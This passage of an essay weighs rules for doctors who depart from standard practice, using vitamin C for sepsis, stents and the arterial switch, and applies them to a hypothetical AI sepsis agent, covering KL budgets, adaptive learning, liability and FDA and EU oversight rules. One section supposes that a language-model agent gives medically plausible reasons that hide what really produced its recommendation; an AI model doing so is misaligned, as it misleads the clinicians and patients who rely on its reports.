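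The COURAGE trial, published in 2007, compared stents plus the best drug treatment with the drugs alone. It followed about 2,300 patients for a median of four and a half years, and about 19% of each group died or had a heart attack. In 2018 a smaller trial, ORBITA, compared stenting with a sham procedure and found no clear advantage even for chest pain. But in 2023 ORBITA-2 found that stents relieved chest pain in patients who had stopped taking drugs for it. Stents therefore have some use in stable disease, but they do much less than many doctors assumed when they adopted them.

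Meanwhile, patients had run the risks of a heart procedure, and hospitals had spent money that could have paid for something more useful. Doctors' confidence also made it hard for patients to give proper consent, since a patient can hardly weigh a treatment's benefits correctly if the doctor overestimates them.

A rule confining stents to research might not have prevented this, because research helped them spread. The early studies compared one procedure with another, but doctors needed to know whether patients who could take drugs needed a procedure at all.

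### The arterial switch

Some babies are born with the heart's two main arteries swapped, so blood returning from the body goes out again without passing through the lungs. In an arterial switch operation, surgeons move the arteries to their proper places. Earl reports that this operation gave worse results than the alternatives for decades before it proved safer and more effective and became the recommended treatment.

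Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of babies die after the older operation. Surgeons learning the new one lose 20 of their first 100 patients, but only 3% after that. Ten more babies die during the learning period than would have died with the older operation. The new operation then saves seven more babies in every 100, so it makes up for the early losses after about 140 more babies, and every baby after that has a better chance of surviving. A randomised trial during the learning period would have found twice as many deaths with the new operation and would probably have ended its use.

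This is a good argument against testing some treatments too early, but it applies mostly to treatments that depend on skill. Surgeons get better at an operation with practice, but a dose of vitamin C works as well on the first patient as on the thousandth, so Marik had much less reason to wait before testing it. The arterial switch is also easier to judge in hindsight. Surgeons in the bad years could not know that their results would eventually overtake those of the alternatives, and few people remember the operations that never improved.

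### The case for confining innovation to research

The physicians Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu think doctors should give a new treatment outside a study only after rigorous research has shown that it works. They allow exceptions when a patient's condition is extremely rare or desperate.

Prasad and Cifu's argument, as Earl presents it, starts from how often established medicine turns out to be wrong. They combined a project that rated the evidence for common treatments with their own review of studies in a leading medical journal. They estimate that if all standard practices were rigorously tested, about 55% would prove beneficial and 35% would prove useless or harmful. If new treatments do no better, more than one in three will fail. New drugs may do far worse, since only 10 to 15% of drug trials show a benefit, even though companies study the drugs extensively before testing them in people.

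Prasad and Cifu then appeal to the doctor's duty to do no harm. A treatment that will probably fail exposes patients to risk with little chance of benefit. If it becomes popular before it is shown to fail, many more people suffer, and the profession loses trust when it has to reverse its advice.

Breast cancer treatment gives those who would confine departures to research another argument. In the 1990s, many doctors believed that very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone-marrow transplant would save women with the disease. About 40,000 women received this treatment outside research, while only about 1,000 joined the trial that eventually found serious side effects and no advantage over standard treatment. When patients can get a new treatment without joining a trial, most have little reason to accept a 50% chance of not getting it, so it takes longer to learn whether the treatment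 works.

The 35% estimate is uncertain because researchers may choose to test the more doubtful practices. The estimate also describes treatments that doctors already accept, so it is only a rough guide to new ones.

Prasad and Cifu's exception would probably have covered Marik's first three patients, whom he considered almost certain to die, but it would not have covered the routine use that followed. The disagreement over a case like this is therefore about the patients treated after those three.

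### Earl's objections

Earl replies that the number of failures matters less than the size of the harms and benefits. Suppose two innovations spread and only one works. If the one that fails is an HIV test and the one that works treats baldness, the result is much worse than the reverse, although the failure rate is 50% in both cases. A failure rate of 35% therefore cannot show on its own whether innovation does more harm than good.

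Doctors have to weigh the duty to avoid harm against the duty to help, or they could never prescribe anything with a serious risk. Deaths that happen because a good treatment arrived late matter as much as deaths caused by a bad one. A trial can also come too early, as the arterial switch shows.

Earl's last objection is that preventing an adult from choosing a treatment they understand is unproven needs a strong justification if the doctor has plausible reasons to think it will help. Earl thinks the danger to other patients is usually too remote to justify this, because any single use contributes little to a treatment's spread.

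The objection about size is correct, but it doesn't settle who must supply the missing evidence. Earl says the duty to avoid harm does not justify banning innovation unless there is clear proof that it does more harm than good. Prasad and Cifu could answer that doctors who want to depart from standard practice should have to supply the evidence. The harm from delay usually lasts only as long as a trial, whereas a useless treatment can remain standard for much longer because doctors have little reason to test what they already believe.

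The argument from choice is weaker here because patients in septic shock are often too ill to choose, and the babies who had the arterial switch could not choose at all. A single use can also be significant. Marik's use of the mixture in three patients led to a study, and more than 3,500 people in Vail and colleagues' data received it.

Psychiatry offers better support for Earl. Ghaemi and Goodwin (2007) argue in *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* that every new class of psychiatric drug began with a doctor's observation or experiment outside a research protocol. In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade noticed that lithium calmed guinea pigs. He took it himself, then gave it to patients with mania. The first patient improved dramatically but suffered toxic effects and died after a year. Cade stopped using lithium but published what he had seen, and other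 researchers later showed in randomised trials that it was safe and effective at lower doses. Ghaemi and Goodwin doubt that a hospital would let Cade do this today.

Ghaemi and Goodwin acknowledge that there is no good data on the overall effects of clinical innovation, and a list of successful drugs leaves out the ideas that failed. The history of lithium supports trials as much as it supports doctors' freedom to innovate, because Cade's experiments produced the idea but doctors learned from trials how to use the drug safely. Ghaemi and Goodwin themselves want innovators to have a sound hypothesis, seek fuller consent and report their results, including unexpected ones.

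### Review by colleagues, fuller consent and registries

Some hospitals and professional societies have adopted rules between a ban and complete freedom. The mildest require doctors to get approval from colleagues before trying something new, to tell the patient that it is new, and to disclose any financial interest they have in it. Earl regards these requirements as part of any acceptable system.

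Such review need not discourage innovation. *Oversight in Surgical Innovation* (Gupta, Muskens and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy at the Hospital for Sick Children under which surgeons get approval from the head of their department and track their results. Many of the surgeons found the policy easy to use and said it encouraged them to innovate, though their responses don't show that patients did better.

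Colleagues can also share a doctor's mistake. Gupta et al. warn that a department has its own biases and conflicts of interest. A panel of heart specialists in the 1990s would probably have readily approved stents, and Marik's hospital agreed to adopt his mixture after three patients. Consent protects patients from treatment they do not want, but it cannot correct a doctor's overconfidence, and news of a promising new treatment may give desperate patients unreasonable hope.

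Registries, in which doctors record how every patient fared, deal more directly with the problem of spread. They can reveal harms early if doctors must record failures too. But Earl warns that published results may encourage others to copy a treatment before anyone has tested it. This happened with vitamin C, whose use rose sharply after Marik carefully collected and published his results. A registry would have contained the same impressive figures, with no randomised comparison to show that they were misleading.

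### A limit on the number of patients

Some hospitals cap the number of patients a doctor can give a new treatment, usually at between three and ten, after which the doctor must move the treatment into an approved study. The International Society for Stem Cell Research recommends a similar limit, "at most a very small number", for unproven stem-cell treatments.

A cap is easy to enforce and makes it hard to postpone research indefinitely. It also reflects how little a few cases can prove. If 60% of patients would survive anyway, three patients given a useless treatment will all survive about 22% of the time, and at least eight out of ten will survive about 17% of the time. Many doctors try new treatments, and those who happen to get such results are the most likely to tell others.

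Earl opposes caps on patient numbers because no single number suits every treatment. Three patients may be enough for a new use of a familiar drug, but far too few for a surgeon to learn a difficult operation. A cap of 100 would give the surgeon time to learn but would do little to stop treatments from spreading. Caps also shut out patients who cannot join the study that follows, for example because they have another illness or live too far away. If a doctor has no money for a study, the treatment stops once the cap is reached.

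Another weakness is that some of these policies lift the cap if the hospital adopts the treatment as its standard of care. Marik's hospital did that after three patients, so a cap with this exception would not have applied to him.

A rule can also depend on the treatment instead of a number. Bernstein, in *"Innovative Treatment" vs Research*, quotes guidance from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists that doctors should move an innovation into formal research if it departs significantly from standard practice, if its risks are unknown or potentially significant, or if they want to draw general conclusions from the results. Vitamin C for sepsis would have met the first condition immediately. The arterial switch would have too, which is a problem if early research would have led surgeons to abandon it.

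### Dual-deviation review

Existing policies for review by colleagues require doctors to justify departing from the best current treatment. Earl proposes a "dual-deviation review", in which doctors would also have to justify using the new treatment outside research, on the grounds that they have a duty to help medicine learn. A doctor who goes ahead without approval could lose the institution's protection and face penalties.

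Acceptable reasons for not doing research would include these:

- the condition is too rare to study
- the treatment is at an early stage and likely to change
- the ethics committee would reject a study now because of problems that more experience could solve
- the doctor has no money for a study and cannot find anyone to collaborate with
- a study exists, but the patient is not eligible or would find it too burdensome to take part

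Reviewers could approve the first few uses and reassess once results came in. If a trial was already under way, they would also check that treating patients outside it did not slow its recruitment.

The table shows how each rule would probably have worked in the three cases.

| | Vitamin C | Stents | Arterial switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in research | Trial after the first dying patients | Trial, but perhaps against the wrong alternative | An early trial probably ends it |
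| Cap of ten patients | Trial from the 11th patient, unless the hospital makes it standard care | Trial, but perhaps against the wrong alternative | An early trial probably ends it |
| Dual-deviation review | Trial after a few patients, unless lack of money excuses it | Reviewers could ask for a comparison with drugs | Continues while surgeons are still improving |

Dual-deviation review is the best option in theory because reviewers can treat a drug and an operation differently. Its success depends on how strictly they judge excuses for working outside research, and allowing lack of funds as an excuse leaves a serious gap. Vitamin C is cheap, and no company stood to profit from a trial. Marik and colleagues reported no funding for their study, and a charitable foundation eventually paid for LOVIT. Under Earl's list, Marik might have been able to cite lack of funds and continue treating patients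 outside research. Earl wants hospitals to provide resources for research alongside the review, and the proposal would be much weaker without them.

Earl concedes that clear caps are more consistent than reviewers' judgement and says that the guidelines for reviewers still need working out. Earl gives no results from a hospital that has used the full policy, so it is unknown how well the policy would work. The policy would also have to apply at every hospital that copied a treatment, because most patients who received Marik's mixture were treated by other doctors.

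### Does the line fall in the right place?

All these proposals accept that research and practice are different activities. A group of bioethicists and doctors including Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp thinks the difference is a poor guide to who needs protection.

They favour a "learning health system", in which hospitals continually analyse the results of ordinary care and use them to improve it. Every treatment there is meant both to help the patient and to add to general knowledge, so the Belmont definition of research no longer distinguishes research from care. Children's cancer care already works much like this, because nearly all young patients enter trials and doctors consider enrolment good care.

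Kass, Faden and their colleagues also deny that research is generally more dangerous than ordinary care. Reviews have found that patients in trials do no worse than patients outside them. Patients in ordinary care receive unnecessary tests and many treatments that nobody has properly tested, and surgeons sometimes do operations they rarely perform. Ordinary care is also not always tailored to the patient, since the treatment often depends on which hospital is nearest or which drugs the insurer covers.

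Kass, Faden and their colleagues think the present rules protect some patients too little and others too much. Sepsis care has examples of both. Marik's unit could give an untested mixture to every eligible patient without research review. The doctors who ran ARISE FLUIDS needed approval to compare early vasopressors with more fluid, although many doctors already used one or the other and a patient's treatment might otherwise have depended on who was on duty. Kass and Faden's group would match oversight to the risk and burden for the patient, whether or not the activity counts as research. They think this would also make it easier to study which ordinary treatments are harmful.

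Defenders of the line between research and care reply that it concerns the doctor's loyalty to the patient as well as risk. The bioethicist Franklin Miller argued in 2006 that medical care is devoted to the patient in a way that research is not. A study may require things that do not serve the patient, such as an extra biopsy or a fixed dose, so patients need to know whether they are in a study or receiving ordinary care. Many already assume that everything in a study has been chosen for their benefit, and a hospital that merged research and care could make this confusion worse.

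The finding that trial patients do no worse comes from trials that ethics committees had approved, so it cannot show that trials would be equally safe with less review. And risk is hardest to estimate for new treatments, where oversight matters most. Before LOVIT, for example, many doctors thought vitamin C was harmless.

Earl takes a position between the two. Collecting anonymous results from innovative treatments usually adds no risk, so Earl would not require research review or special consent for it. But such data cannot replace a randomised trial. Earl still treats research as a separate activity, and thinks doctors should have to explain why they avoid it.

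Kass, Faden and their colleagues have the stronger case on studies that compare two accepted treatments, where full review can be very burdensome and protect patients from very little. Their argument gives less reason to relax review when a study exposes patients to something they would not otherwise face. It also supports adding oversight of risky innovation, which Prasad, Cifu and Earl all call for in some form.

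### How doctors handle the line

Rules that treat innovation, research and ordinary practice differently work only if doctors can tell the three apart. *A Multidisciplinary Model for the Governance of Clinical Innovation* (Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth, 2025) reports interviews with 31 Australian doctors in surgery, reproductive medicine and cancer care. Most considered innovation different from both research and standard practice but could not say clearly where the boundaries were. Some cancer specialists saw innovation as part of everyday care, or as the same as enrolling patients in trials.

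The doctors disagreed particularly about whether off-label prescribing was innovation. Many gave it as an example, but others thought it too common to count. Some worried that nobody collected the results. Earlier studies, mostly of surgeons, had found similar confusion about how to define innovation and how to distinguish it from ordinary variation in surgeons' techniques.

The Australian interviews show what confuses experienced innovators, but they can't show how common the confusion is, because Wiersma and colleagues looked for doctors known for innovation and interviewed 31 of the 163 people they invited. Still, if even these doctors cannot tell an innovation from a small adjustment, a policy that relies on doctors to report their own innovations will miss some, because a surgeon who regards a change as a small adjustment will not ask for a review.

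Some innovations are accidental. The doctors described how a standard fertility treatment began when a team trying to place sperm just under the shell of an egg injected it into the egg itself, and a pregnancy followed. A committee could have reviewed the technique only from the second attempt onward.

Wiersma and colleagues propose choosing the type of oversight by asking whether an innovation is deliberate or accidental, major or minor, complicated or simplifying, and necessary or voluntary. They apply these questions to transvaginal mesh. Surgeons introduced this implant in the late 1990s without formal oversight, and it harmed hundreds of thousands of women. The change was deliberate, major and complicated, so under their model it would have required written approval, informed consent and a national registry.

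The model works less well for vitamin C. Wiersma and colleagues expect complicated innovations to carry more risk, which is often true for a single patient. But complicated treatments also spread slowly, because hospitals have to buy equipment and train staff. Marik's mixture was three cheap, familiar drugs, so any intensive-care unit could start giving it the day its doctors read about it.

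## Where does the comparison between clinicians and AI agents hold, and where does it break?

Engineers have ways to limit how far an agent departs from human practice, and medicine has rules for doctors who depart from it. We can apply both to the emergency department patient, who still has low blood pressure after a litre of fluid. The agent recommends a vasopressor and no more fluid, which doctors choose 1% of the time in the invented figures used so far.

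### Five tests of one recommendation

| Test | Question | Evidence needed | Result for the early vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL budget | How far is the agent's policy from the doctors' policy? | Both policies' probabilities | Depends on the budget |
| Support boundary | Do the records contain enough similar cases? | Records of past treatment | Excluded with ten cases |
| Belmont definition | Is the aim to help this patient, or to learn something general? | The hospital's purpose and plans | Practice, unless the hospital is also studying the treatment |
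| Helsinki paragraph 37 | Are approved options inadequate, and has the doctor taken advice, weighed the risks and obtained consent? | Trial results, expert advice, the patient's consent | Probably does not apply |
| Bolam test | Would a responsible body of doctors support it, for reasons that make sense? | Expert testimony | Probably acceptable |

The results for the three medical tests are inferences, because the people who wrote those tests had doctors in mind.

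An agent that always makes this choice diverges from the doctors by 4.61 nats each time. A budget of 10 nats for the whole stay would allow two such choices but not three. A budget of 1 nat for this decision would let the agent choose the vasopressor for up to about 36% of similar patients. The budget limits the policy as a whole, so it doesn't determine whether this patient should be one of them.

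With only ten recorded cases, BCQ would exclude the treatment and SPIBB would let the agent choose it only as often as doctors did. ARISE FLUIDS, the trial that found no clear difference between early vasopressors and more fluid, would change this only if engineers added its 1,000 patients to the records. The treatment would then have about 510 cases, and both methods would allow it. The distance from the recorded policy would fall to about 1.4 nats, even if no doctor had changed their mind.

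The Belmont test depends on purpose, and an agent's purpose is unclear, so a committee would probably look at the hospital's instead. Helsinki paragraph 37 covers unproven treatments, and early vasopressors hardly count as unproven now that a large trial has tested them. While that trial was recruiting, a strict reader could have objected that the patient still had an approved option (more fluid) and that the doctor should consider the trial first.

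A court would apply the Bolam test to the doctor who followed the recommendation. English courts have accepted the views of very small minorities of doctors, and ARISE FLUIDS gives this minority a good reason for its view.

### Where the tests agree

All five tests start from what doctors already do or accept, so they all work poorly when usual practice is wrong. Doctors used to wait for a central catheter before giving vasopressors. An agent that recommended giving them through a peripheral line then would have diverged from the doctors by many nats, with few recorded cases to support it. A doctor who did the same might have struggled to find colleagues willing to testify in support.

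The medical tests leave more room to correct bad practice than a KL budget or a support boundary does. Since Bolitho, a judge can reject a common practice that makes no sense. The Belmont Report and the Declaration of Helsinki both direct new treatments towards research, which can reveal that the old treatment was worse. A KL budget or a support boundary changes only when doctors change what they do or when somebody adds new records.

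Engineers and hospitals both count cases too, but they use the counts in opposite ways. SPIBB restricts an agent until there are enough cases, because bad estimates are most likely early on. A cap on innovation restricts a doctor after a certain number of cases, to keep a treatment from spreading before anyone has tested it. An agent used in many hospitals poses both risks.

### Unusual is not the same as wrong

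The technical tests measure how unusual an action is, while the medical tests mainly assess its purpose, the reasons and evidence for it, and whether the patient agreed.

Suppose the patient has fluid on the lungs, which a doctor at the bedside can see but the agent's data do not show. Giving more fluid is still the most common choice for patients with the same recorded data. An agent that always recommends it would pass the technical tests, because it is only 0.11 nats from the doctors' practice and well within what the records cover. But a doctor who saw the state of the lungs and gave a large volume of fluid anyway might well be negligent, because they would struggle to find a responsible body of colleagues to defend the decision.

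A computer can apply the technical tests to every decision before it takes effect, while courts usually apply the Bolam test years later, and only if the patient sues. But neither technical test would give a different result if the patient had refused the treatment.

### One agent, thousands of patients

A doctor who adopts a bad rule harms only their own patients unless colleagues copy it, but an agent used in many hospitals can apply a bad rule in all of them on the same day.

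Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat ten patients with septic shock a year, and each doctor has a 1% chance of adopting a rule that kills an extra 5% of patients. If they decide independently, about ten doctors will adopt it and about five more patients will die. Now suppose one agent makes the decisions for all 10,000 patients, with the same 1% chance of adopting the rule. It has a 99% chance of causing no extra deaths and a 1% chance of causing about 500. The average is five deaths either way, but a health service that can cope with a few extra deaths each year may be unprepared for 500 at once.

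Doctors' errors are correlated too, as the overuse of stents showed. But doctors usually adopt a treatment gradually. Even Marik's vitamin C mixture reached fewer than 3% of septic shock patients in the American hospitals that Vail and colleagues studied. A software update could make an agent start giving a treatment to all its patients overnight.

Uniform treatment also makes errors harder to find. If every patient gets an early vasopressor, researchers will have no current patients who got more fluid instead to compare them with. Much of the evidence that engineers use to evaluate agents comes from doctors treating similar patients differently, even though such disagreement looks like a flaw in ordinary care.

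Rules that protect patients one at a time are poorly suited to this risk. In 2022, an advisory committee to HHS made a similar point about AI research, writing that the most important harms fall on groups but that most review boards would interpret the rules as barring them from considering such harms.

Copies of the same agent can also come to behave differently. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that a system that learns from its patients changes over time, and that copies in different hospitals will learn different things. For example, a copy in a hospital with many kidney patients might learn to give less fluid. An error in one copy would then be less likely to occur in every hospital.

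But each copy would need its own monitoring, and more copies mean more chances for one to go badly wrong. If each of 100 copies independently has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Hatherley and Sparrow add that some copies may stop improving while others get better, so the quality of a patient's care would depend on the hospital.

Manufacturers may be able to keep the copies alike through federated learning, in which hospitals keep their own data but train a shared model. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that a shared model may suit the largest group of patients and serve others worse, or even be mediocre for everyone. Judging by the arithmetic above, a shared model also brings back the small chance of a very large error.

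### Is a learning agent doing research?

A "locked" system stops learning before hospitals use it, while an "adaptive" one keeps learning from patients. Bioethicists disagree about whether using an adaptive system counts as research.

The argument that training a clinical model during use counts as research starts with how such models are developed. *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) sets out three stages of research: exploring old records, running the model on current patients' data without letting it affect care, and testing whether using it helps patients. Some bioethicists conclude that if training a model on patients' data is research before the model enters use, it is still research afterwards. The patient would usually do just as well with a locked copy, which doesn't learn, so the learning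 is for the benefit of other people. The manufacturer also has a reason to want unusual patients to use the system, whether or not it suits them, because their data are especially valuable.

These bioethicists would require hospitals to get research review, and probably patients' consent, for most adaptive systems, although a committee might waive consent where the risk was low. They make an exception for a device that learns only about its own patient, such as an implant that predicts one person's seizures. Learning pooled across patients would be especially hard to justify, because some patients would take on risk for an update that made care worse for people like them.

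Others reject this conclusion. Aquino and Carter (2024), in *Adaptive Medical Machine Learning Models Should Not Be Classified as Perpetual Research*, still think such systems need new regulation. Binkley, Meda and de Lara (2024), in *Discerning the Nature of MAMLS*, ask whether the learning is research, quality improvement or both. Quality improvement, which uses data to improve care in a particular setting, often escapes research review. Another reply, listed by ELSIhub, has a title that describes adaptive learning as "not research at all".

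Some of the disagreement comes from the Belmont definition. *Rethinking the Regulatory Triggers for Prospective Ethics Review* (2021) calls "generalizable knowledge" an ambiguous standard, which covers some activities that don't need prior review and misses others that do. Lantos (2020), in *The Belmont Report and Innovative Clinical Research*, argues that ordinary care now raises many of the same problems as research. Health systems use patients' data to standardise treatment and improve efficiency, so a doctor's loyalty may be divided between the patient and the system's targets. Lantos would put all these activities under one system of oversight.

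It matters whether a sepsis agent only learns from its treatments or also chooses some of them in order to learn. If it always gives the treatment it considers best and engineers use the results to update it, the patient whose record goes into the update takes on little extra risk beyond that to privacy and from any additional tests. A bad update mainly endangers later patients. Testing the update before release helps protect those patients, but asking the earlier patient for consent does not.

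An agent that sometimes chooses a treatment to find out how well it works is much closer to running a clinical trial. SPIBB is a borderline case because it keeps giving a rare treatment as often as doctors did, which gradually produces evidence about it. If the hospital keeps that 1% to learn whether the treatment works, this seems to count as research under the Belmont test. If the hospital is only following the doctors' habits, the answer is less clear, although patients receive the same treatments either way. This is an inference from the Belmont wording, and a committee might disagree.

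In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) sort systems by risk rather than by purpose. Risk depends on how likely and serious the harms are, and on how uncertain those estimates are. A "standard" use adds no risk beyond what current practice accepts. An "innovative" use departs moderately from usual practice and an "experimental" use departs significantly, and both need approval from a research ethics committee. They class software that writes discharge summaries as standard, software that judges how urgently emergency patients need care as innovative, and software that selects embryos as experimental.

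The degree of departure therefore matters in medical ethics too, but Allen and colleagues apply it to introducing a whole system. A sepsis agent could pass that review and later make an individual recommendation that no doctor would. They do call for regular monitoring, and a system can move into a higher category if its risks change, but they deliberately set no numerical thresholds.

In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) propose merging use and research, so that a hospital trains, uses and monitors a system at the same time. They compare this to early-stage drug trials in which researchers use each patient's result to decide how to treat the next. They also cite a count of only 86 randomised trials of machine learning in medicine worldwide by 2024, so testing does need to be easier. Ordinary research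 review is a poor fit for constant updates because, as Reid and Greene (2023) note in *Gathering speed and countering tensions in the rapid learning health system*, researchers must follow a fixed protocol and seek an amendment for each change.

A sepsis agent that acts alone would be a bad place to start with continual learning. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the risks of continual learning may outweigh the benefits in high-risk uses and in fully autonomous systems. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* warns that an unvalidated update during a trial may endanger patients. Nichol et al. (2026) observe that regulators must still work out how established research ethics applies to tools that make recommendations without a specialist's oversight.

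A more cautious proposal is to let the system learn in a few hospitals, treat that as research, and only then release the improved version elsewhere. This would be slower, but it would limit how many patients one bad update could affect.

Silent testing is useful before any of this. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports researchers' warning that many models fail in real settings, and that a tool may work in one hospital but not in another. A silent trial of the sepsis agent would show how often it departed from doctors' choices, and for which patients. It could not show whether those patients would have done better on the agent's treatment, because they would all have received the doctors' treatment.

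### Who answers for a departure?

Sethi explains that Britain's General Medical Council can investigate a doctor who departs recklessly from accepted practice, a tribunal can restrict the doctor's right to practise, and, in the worst cases, a death can lead to a charge of gross negligence manslaughter. Nobody can sue an agent or strike it off the medical register, so these threats can deter only the people around it.

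When an AI agent harms a patient, responsibility may be hard to assign. The doctor did not design the agent, the manufacturer did not treat the patient, and the hospital may have bought the system in good faith. If the agent has continued to learn, the version that caused the harm may be one that nobody has examined. Sundholm (2025), in *Frontiers of Medtech*, discusses "common enterprise liability", under which the parties behind an adaptive and opaque system share liability. This could spare an injured patient having to prove whose mistake it was.

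In *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*, Mitchell (2024) reports that Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer of a Boston teaching hospital, would have doctors supervise an adaptive system as they supervise a trainee. Weiss points out that people and machines are both fallible and biased, and both keep changing. One advantage of his proposal is that a particular doctor would be responsible for the agent. But a trainee who managed septic shock well last month will probably manage it well next month, whereas an adaptive system can suddenly lose what it learned earlier, which Hatherley and Sparrow describe as "catastrophic forgetting". They also think such systems may change faster than doctors can adjust their trust in them. And no supervisor could watch an agent's decisions about thousands of patients as closely as a trainee's decisions about a few.

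The doctor's judgement may also weaken. Yiadom argues in *The Ethics of Integration* that ethicists should examine both the accuracy of AI and how it changes the way people reach decisions. If the agent pre-fills the vasopressor order, a busy doctor may sign it without thinking it through, and the Bolam test would then apply to a decision the doctor had barely made.

Patients may not know that an agent was involved. Hatherley and Sparrow note that doctors do not usually have to tell patients which technologies informed their advice. They think consent becomes harder when the system helps to deliver the treatment, because the system's risks may have changed since the patient's last visit.

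### Are the agent's reasons its real ones?

Since Bolitho, a doctor's defence has depended on reasons that stand up to logic. An agent built on a language model can also give reasons, but they may not describe what produced its recommendation. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because the records showed that they did well. These patients did well because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A language model asked to defend the same rating could probably write a medically plausible justification without mentioning the pattern in the records.

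Doctors also give reasons that are not their real ones, sometimes without realising it. An agent's reasons are easier to check. If it writes that it stopped fluid because of the patient's lungs, engineers can give it the same case with clear lungs and see whether the recommendation changes. Ren and Liao's test with lactate values worked the same way. A court can ask a doctor what she would have done if the lungs had been clear, but it has to rely on her answer.

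Allen and colleagues think hospitals can use a system without an explanation of how it works if there is good evidence that it does. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades on that basis. This argument is persuasive for recommendations that an agent makes often, because researchers can measure the results, but much less so for rare deviations. If only ten patients have ever received a treatment, their outcomes prove very little. Doctors then have to rely more on whether the agent's reasons make sense, most of all when it departs furthest from practice.

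### Where an agent is easier to oversee

When an agent departs from usual practice, it can leave a much better record than a doctor does. The hospital can save every recommendation along with the patient's data, the version of the agent and the probability it gave to each option. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a review of agents for kidney care, describes systems that act only within set limits of authority and leave a traceable record. Even experienced doctors can struggle to say when a change in their own practice becomes an innovation. A computer can flag every choice that doctors make less than 1% of the time, although someone still has to decide which of those choices are bad.

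Engineers can also rerun an agent's decisions, testing a new version on the records of thousands of past patients and listing every case where it disagrees with the old one, before it treats anyone. A hospital could not test a surgeon on that many cases before allowing a new operation. Festor and colleagues used much the same method to check the AI Clinician against past records.

If an AI agent turns out to have a fault, the hospital can restore an earlier version everywhere at once. Doctors are much slower to abandon a treatment they believe in, as the history of stents suggests. But the hospital can act quickly only if someone has noticed the fault and kept the earlier version. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that many leading language models are closed products that hospitals reach through a vendor's service, so the hospital may not have a copy to restore. Restoring the old version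 also doesn't help patients the faulty one has already harmed, and there could be thousands of them if every hospital was using the same agent.

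## What do current rules ask of AI systems that depart from usual practice?

A company that wanted to sell the sepsis agent to American hospitals would probably need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. The FDA would assess whether the agent was safe and effective for its stated use. It would not normally examine individual recommendations, even ones that 99 doctors in 100 would never make. Most rules for medical AI in late 2026 work this way. The most detailed rules on what an AI system should do when it disagrees with people come from AI companies.

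### Changes agreed in advance

The maker of an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change. That suits a hip implant better than software that engineers retrain every few months. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker asks the FDA to authorise future changes as part of the original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the maker describe each planned change, explain how it will carry out and test the change, and assess the risks. Once the plan is authorised, the maker can release those changes without applying again, though Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that some modifications still require a new application.

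Suppose the FDA has authorised the sepsis agent to advise doctors who treat adults, along with a plan to retrain it every year on new records. The plan requires each new version to do at least as well as the authorised one on a fixed set of test patients. After engineers add the ARISE FLUIDS patients to the records, the agent recommends an early vasopressor for 40% of patients like the one in the emergency department, up from 1%. Few doctors treat patients this way, but if the new version passes the test, the maker could probably release it under the plan.

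The maker could not use the same plan to offer the agent for children, or to connect it to infusion pumps so that it sets the doses itself. Both changes alter what the device is for, so each would need a new application even if the agent only ever gave the doses that most doctors choose.

How well a plan like this protects patients depends on its tests. Estimates from old records have made some sepsis agents look implausibly good, so a test that relied on such estimates could let a bad version through. Performance can also fall by ten percentage points over ten updates if each new version only has to come within one point of the previous one, much as an agent drifts when engineers keep resetting its reference policy. Comparing every version with the one the FDA reviewed would prevent these small losses from adding up.

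### What a clinician must be able to check

In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision support programs from the legal definition of a medical device, which makes them exempt from device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the exclusion. An exempt program can't analyse medical images or signals. It must give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them and so does not rely mainly on the software.

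According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its label state the software's purpose, intended patients and required data, and describe in plain language how its makers developed and tested the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* explains that the professional should also see the relevant facts about the patient and what is not known.

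The FDA says that software meant for time-critical decisions might not leave time for independent review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined "time-critical". The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

The sepsis agent would therefore probably count as a device, because a doctor treating septic shock may have only minutes to decide. This would be true even if the agent always recommended more fluid, as most doctors would. A program that advised a clinic doctor to try a rarely used drug for long-standing high blood pressure could be exempt, because the doctor would have time to read the trials it cited and notice that a kidney test was missing. In both cases, whether the FDA regulates the software depends on whether the doctor can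 check the advice, and hardly at all on how unusual it is.

Usual practice matters indirectly when a program offers only one option. Hooper Lundy, another law firm, reports that the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. The FDA had in mind cases where only one option is appropriate, and a treatment most doctors don't choose will seldom be the only appropriate one. After ARISE FLUIDS, for example, both more fluid and an early vasopressor look defensible. A developer who wanted to keep a program exempt would be wise to have it list both, which would also show the doctor what the usual treatment was.

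### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and to stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign this job to people with the necessary training and authority.

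A sepsis agent could satisfy much of this if doctors could reject its vasopressor recommendation and switch it off, but not if it started the drug automatically and staff had no way to intervene. The Act doesn't require the agent to warn the doctor that a recommendation is rare, though a maker could reasonably add such a warning to help staff notice unexpected behaviour. The duty to allow an override applies whether the recommendation is rare or as ordinary as a routine dose of fluid.

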